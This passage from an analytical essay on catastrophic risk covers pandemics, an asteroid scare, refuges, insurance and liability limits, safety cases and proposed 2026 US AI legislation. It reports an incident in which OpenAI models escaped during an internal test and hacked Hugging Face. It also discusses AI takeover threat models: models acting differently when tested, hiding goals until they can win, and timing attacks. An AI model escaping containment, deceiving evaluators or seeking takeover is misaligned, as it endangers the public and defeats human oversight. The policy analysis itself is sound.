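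Frequent events also make it easier to tell whether a program works. If outbreaks happen ten times a year and a program halves that rate, officials will typically see about 10 outbreaks in two years instead of 20. If the program had no effect, the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would be about 1 percent. For events that happen once a century, collecting the same evidence would take 2,000 years. Hanson points out that track records therefore provide little evidence about whether engineers can keep a promise that a dike will fail only once a century, or whether police can keep a promise to maintain order during a social collapse.

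Getting better at stopping small events can also make large ones less likely. In the model of epidemics that stop growing at a random time, raising the stopping rate by a sixth raises α from 0.6 to 0.7 and halves the chance that an outbreak grows a thousandfold. Health workers can measure within a few years how fast they stop small outbreaks, but the benefit extends to the largest ones only if their methods still work when hospitals are full and workers are ill.

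### Spending after COVID-19

COVID-19 should have been an ideal lesson, since it killed millions of people but left governments and economies standing. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes how little governments did to prepare before the pandemic and how little they have done since. In 2019 a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year. At $2 for everyone alive, that is about $16 billion a year, a thousandth of the $16 trillion that COVID-19 is estimated to have cost the United States alone.

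At least 11 high-level panels have recommended improvements since the 2009 influenza pandemic, but governments never made most of these improvements. Even after COVID-19, they funded only a fraction of what the experts asked for. The essay suggests that voters reward politicians for relief after a disaster and give them little credit for preparing for one.

The COVID-19 pandemic brought lasting gains in knowledge, especially about how to make vaccines quickly, and in May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted an international agreement on pandemics. But the pandemic turned some voters against the tools that had worked. In August 2025 the US health department canceled nearly $500 million of projects to develop vaccines with mRNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines. A moderate disaster therefore reliably supplies data, but it can either increase or reduce political support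 for preparedness.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was a test that hurt nobody. A telescope in Chile first detected it in December 2024, two days after its closest approach to the Earth. It is about 60 m wide, large enough to devastate a city. By February 18, 2025, NASA put the chance that it would hit the Earth on December 22, 2032 at 3.1 percent, the highest ever recorded for an asteroid of that size or larger. Within a week the chance had fallen to almost zero.

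This rise and fall is normal. Early observations leave a long line of possible positions for the asteroid on the day, and the chance of an impact is roughly the share of that line that the Earth covers. If every point were equally likely, a 3.1 percent chance would mean a line about 410,000 km long, 32 times the width of the Earth. Each new observation shortens the line, so the chance rises while the Earth is still on it. In about 31 cases out of 32, later observations show that the Earth is no longer on the line, and the chance falls to zero.

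The institutions worked. An international network of observatories issued a formal warning once the chance passed 1 percent, and a sister group of space agencies discussed whether to plan a deflection mission. Astronomers booked time on the world's largest telescopes and published each new estimate, including the alarming ones. But nobody had to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city, so those parts of the plan remain untested. The late discovery also exposed a known gap in surveys, which have found only a small share of asteroids this size.

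### When practice on small events backfires

Preparing for small events can make large ones worse. Hanson's clearest case is the usual advice for a fire in a tall building, which is to stay put until told to move. This is sensible for a small fire on another floor but was disastrous at the World Trade Center in 2001. A second case is nuclear weapons, which may discourage small wars while making a very large one possible. Putting out every small forest fire also makes large ones worse, because unburned fuel builds up.

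His earthquake example is weaker because it relies on advice that most earthquake safety experts reject. He reports a claim that people should lie beside something solid, because those who hide under a desk will be crushed if the building collapses. Experts reject this partly because falling objects injure far more people than collapsing buildings do in countries with good building codes. The conflict he describes is still possible. He suspects that politics rewards preparing for the most common situation, even when a rarer one accounts for more of the expected harm.

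Drilling for small events is worthwhile if large events grow from them, as epidemics do, but it is risky if large events need a different response.

### Refuges

Refuges provide resilience but do not prevent catastrophes. Whether they are worth building depends on the cap discussed earlier. If people differ little in their ability to survive, an event almost never leaves a population close to the minimum needed for recovery, so a refuge would rarely determine whether the population recovers. Hanson thinks a few extra survivors could matter if people differ a lot.

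He sets demanding conditions:

- A refuge has to withstand the initial disaster, and then be isolated, well defended or secret enough to keep desperate people from looting it.
- It needs enough people for a healthy gene pool, or a way to add to the pool later, such as a sperm bank.
- Its supplies have to suit a tiny society. A hundred people can't run a factory, so hunting and farming tools would be more useful than computers.
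- Its occupants need matching skills. Hanson suggests rotating in real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, and testing the whole scheme by isolating people for long periods.

In his model of war deaths, halving the number of people that humanity needs to recover has about the same benefit as making such wars 25 percent less frequent. He also says that reducing the number from 1,000 to 10 would be like making such wars 50 times rarer. This overstates the benefit, because his exponent of 0.41 gives a factor of 100^0.41, or between six and seven.

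Beckstead thinks more refuges would add limited protection, because isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing bunkers already provide some of it. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of seven kinds of global catastrophe including nuclear war and pandemics, finds no place that is resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range but would depend on continued trade. Some features that protect a region conflict with each other, and a refuge built for one danger may be poorly placed for another.

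None of this helps much against an enemy that looks for survivors. A refuge would have to hide from a hostile AI for as long as the AI stayed in power, not just for the few years it has to hide from looters.

### Why insurance and liability fail at the extreme

People make most technologies safe by trial and error. Engineers study a crash and fix the fault, insurers charge more for risky designs, and courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. Each of these works only if people survive to learn from the accident, collect insurance or sue.

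Catastrophes far smaller than extinction can overwhelm insurance. Insurance works because many people pay into a pool and only a few collect from it, so one event that hits everyone empties the pool. Very fat tails are a problem even if losses are independent. With α = 0.7, the average loss per policy is typically about seven times as high for an insurer with 100 policies as for an insurer with one, because a larger pool is more likely to include a giant claim. According to AI as Normal Technology, the insurance market Lloyd's has said that cyber losses could greatly exceed what insurers can absorb, and Lloyd's does not cover severe state-backed attacks.

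Liability has a similar limit, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $50 trillion in damage. The expected harm to everyone else is $50 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $500 million. A developer that cared only about its owners would therefore spend at most a hundredth of what preventing the disaster is worth to everyone else. If the disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to hear a lawsuit, so liability would give the developer no reason to prevent it beyond its own wish to survive.

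Courts could narrow this gap by making companies pay far more than the actual damage after a near miss. That would work for AI misuse, and perhaps for clumsy early failures, but again smaller versions of the disaster must happen first, so that there is something to sue over.

### What can replace trial and error

For all-or-nothing risks, developers have to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. One method is a safety case, a structured argument that a system will not cause a catastrophe in a particular use. The nuclear and offshore oil industries already use safety cases. For an AI model, developers would list the ways it could do extreme harm and show, for each, that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Outside experts would then look for mistakes in the argument.

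Testing alone can't support such an argument. If a model behaves well in n independent trials, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and at that rate a model used a billion times a day could still fail 1,000 times a day. The trials also have to resemble real use, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave differently in tests.

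A third possibility is to limit how fast AI capabilities increase. If each new model were only slightly more capable than the last, its first failures would more often be small enough to survive. The aim would be to make smaller versions of AI takeover possible, since it otherwise has none. A limit would help less against a system that hid its goals until it could win.

### Approval before release and liability after harm

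All of these ideas appear in bills before the US Congress, none of which had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the loosest and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on independent organizations for testing.

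The SAFE AI Act combines approval with liability. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

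Other proposals rely more heavily on one approach, such as liability. A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would let people sue AI developers under ordinary product liability for injuries, property damage or financial loss, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). Liability suits the many harms after which someone can sue and the company can still pay.

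Requiring approval before release makes sense when the possible harm is too large to compensate for. Suppose that a three-month review delays $5 billion in benefits. Preventing a $1 billion accident would not justify that delay. But at $7 million per life, the death of everyone alive would cost about $56,000 trillion, so the review would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 11 million. However, nobody can check whether a review has so small an effect.

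The timing of the check also matters. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped onto the internet during an internal test and hacked into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applied only to public release would have come too late to prevent this. The SAFE AI Act's tests would also cover internal use.

A regulator also needs enough people to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint, points out that a release gate is only as effective as the agency that runs it. It suggests that because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would start only after 18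 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would take effect almost immediately.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and a federal judge agreed. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by a leading developer has caused harm on that scale. The test doesn't require past harm, but a judge may find it hard to call a disaster imminent when nothing like it has ever happened.

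### The case for resilience

Some researchers think this emphasis on controlling models is a mistake. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society will need defenses that work even when somebody has a dangerous model. They consider resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to make it central, with alignment as only one of many other measures.

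*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) supports the claim of neglect. It finds that these policies focus on prevention and include little about who would do what if it failed. The benefits of being ready are spread across society while the costs fall on a few organizations, so too few pay for it. On the other hand, ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". The more than 50 experts ITPro consulted couldn't agree on what the term means, so it is hard to tell how much of the money would go to what Kapoor and colleagues have in mind.

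Resilience helps only if the harm is survivable. A backup power grid, for example, is useful after a cyberattack but not after a permanent takeover. Many AI disasters would be survivable, though. Going by the medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament, even the experts thought that about three quarters of AI catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity would leave survivors.

Resilience in the broad sense can also make a takeover harder. Secure software, screening of DNA orders and power stations that people can run by hand lower an AI's odds of success, so they are partly prevention in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms. If an AI waits to attack until its odds are good enough, and those odds grow tenfold a year, defenses that cut them by a factor of ten delay the attack by a year. If developers also have a 30 percent chance each year of replacing the system, that delay lowers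 the chance of a successful takeover by 30 percent. If the AI's odds grow a thousandfold a year, the same defenses delay the attack by only four months and lower the chance of a successful takeover by about 11 percent.

The value of resilience against an AI takeover depends on how fast society can strengthen its defenses compared with how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues expect human institutions to determine how fast AI affects society, which favors resilience. Someone who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence should spend more on prevention.

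### Whether warnings change policy

Beckstead doubts that the lessons of a moderate disaster would carry over to other kinds of danger, though people who expect such disasters often hope that one will prompt better preparation for the next. In his GiveWell post, he notes that people still cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for biosecurity, but it did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons.

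A commenter, Soeren Mindermann, replied that the 1918 pandemic was not a failure of international coordination, and that a catastrophe involving such a failure might teach countries to cooperate on other dangers too. Beckstead was not persuaded, because coordination failures had contributed to many terrible wars without making countries noticeably better at cooperating on climate change. He may understate what people learned, since the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but those institutions were built mainly to prevent another war.

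A warning event can also weaken defenses against later crises. Another commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that crises cluster, and that the First World War arguably caused or worsened both the 1918 pandemic and the Second World War. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a smaller example. In 1977, a terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, where congestion forced them to taxi on the runway. Two of them collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

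The AI incidents of 2026 test whether near misses without victims can do better. The first reaction was muted. A late-July commentary, Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), complained that people were treating the OpenAI escape as a "giant oopsie" that called for no new laws. AI as Normal Technology adds that the incident drew far less attention than an Anthropic researcher's later resignation and prediction that AI could kill everyone. Hacks are in the news every day, and this one did no known harm to ordinary people.

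Lawmakers paid more attention. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several bills from the following weeks, including one that would require AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. Two representatives cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced a bill on rogue agents. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act cited recent incidents as a reason to hurry when they released their outline in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

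It is hard to say how much of this the incidents caused. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in the same week that news of the escape broke, but he did so after years of work on AI rules, so the escape can't have prompted it. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status* reports that a Senate committee still postponed work on its AI bills at the end of July because the parties could not agree. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". The incidents seem to have made stronger bills possible, but five months later Congress had passed none of them.

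### Waiting for a warning that may not come

Waiting for clearer evidence has advantages. Rules written too early may target the wrong problem, and Beckstead expects much of the preparation for a new technology to become easier as it gets closer. Waiting is often reasonable for dangers with many smaller versions, because the first disasters will probably be survivable.

For an all-or-nothing risk, the value of waiting depends on the chance that a warning comes first and leaves enough time to act. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 10 percent, and good rules would cut it to 2 percent. Suppose also that warnings come three years before the takeover on average, and that this lead time follows an exponential distribution. In the last column below, a government needs two and a half years after a warning to pass a law and bring it into force.

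| Chance that a warning comes first | Risk if rules start now | Risk if the government waits but can act at once | Risk if it waits and needs 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 2% | 6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 9.2% | 9.7% |

A government that responds slowly loses most of the benefit of a warning, even when a warning is very likely. Mengesha suggests borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic planning, where organizations commit in advance to shared procedures. A government could decide now which events would trigger which limits on AI, and so cut the delay from two and a half years to six months. With a 50 percent chance of a warning, the shorter delay would lower the risk from 8.3 to 6.6 percent. About three quarters of the remaining risk would come from takeovers that gave no warning, which only rules already in force could prevent.
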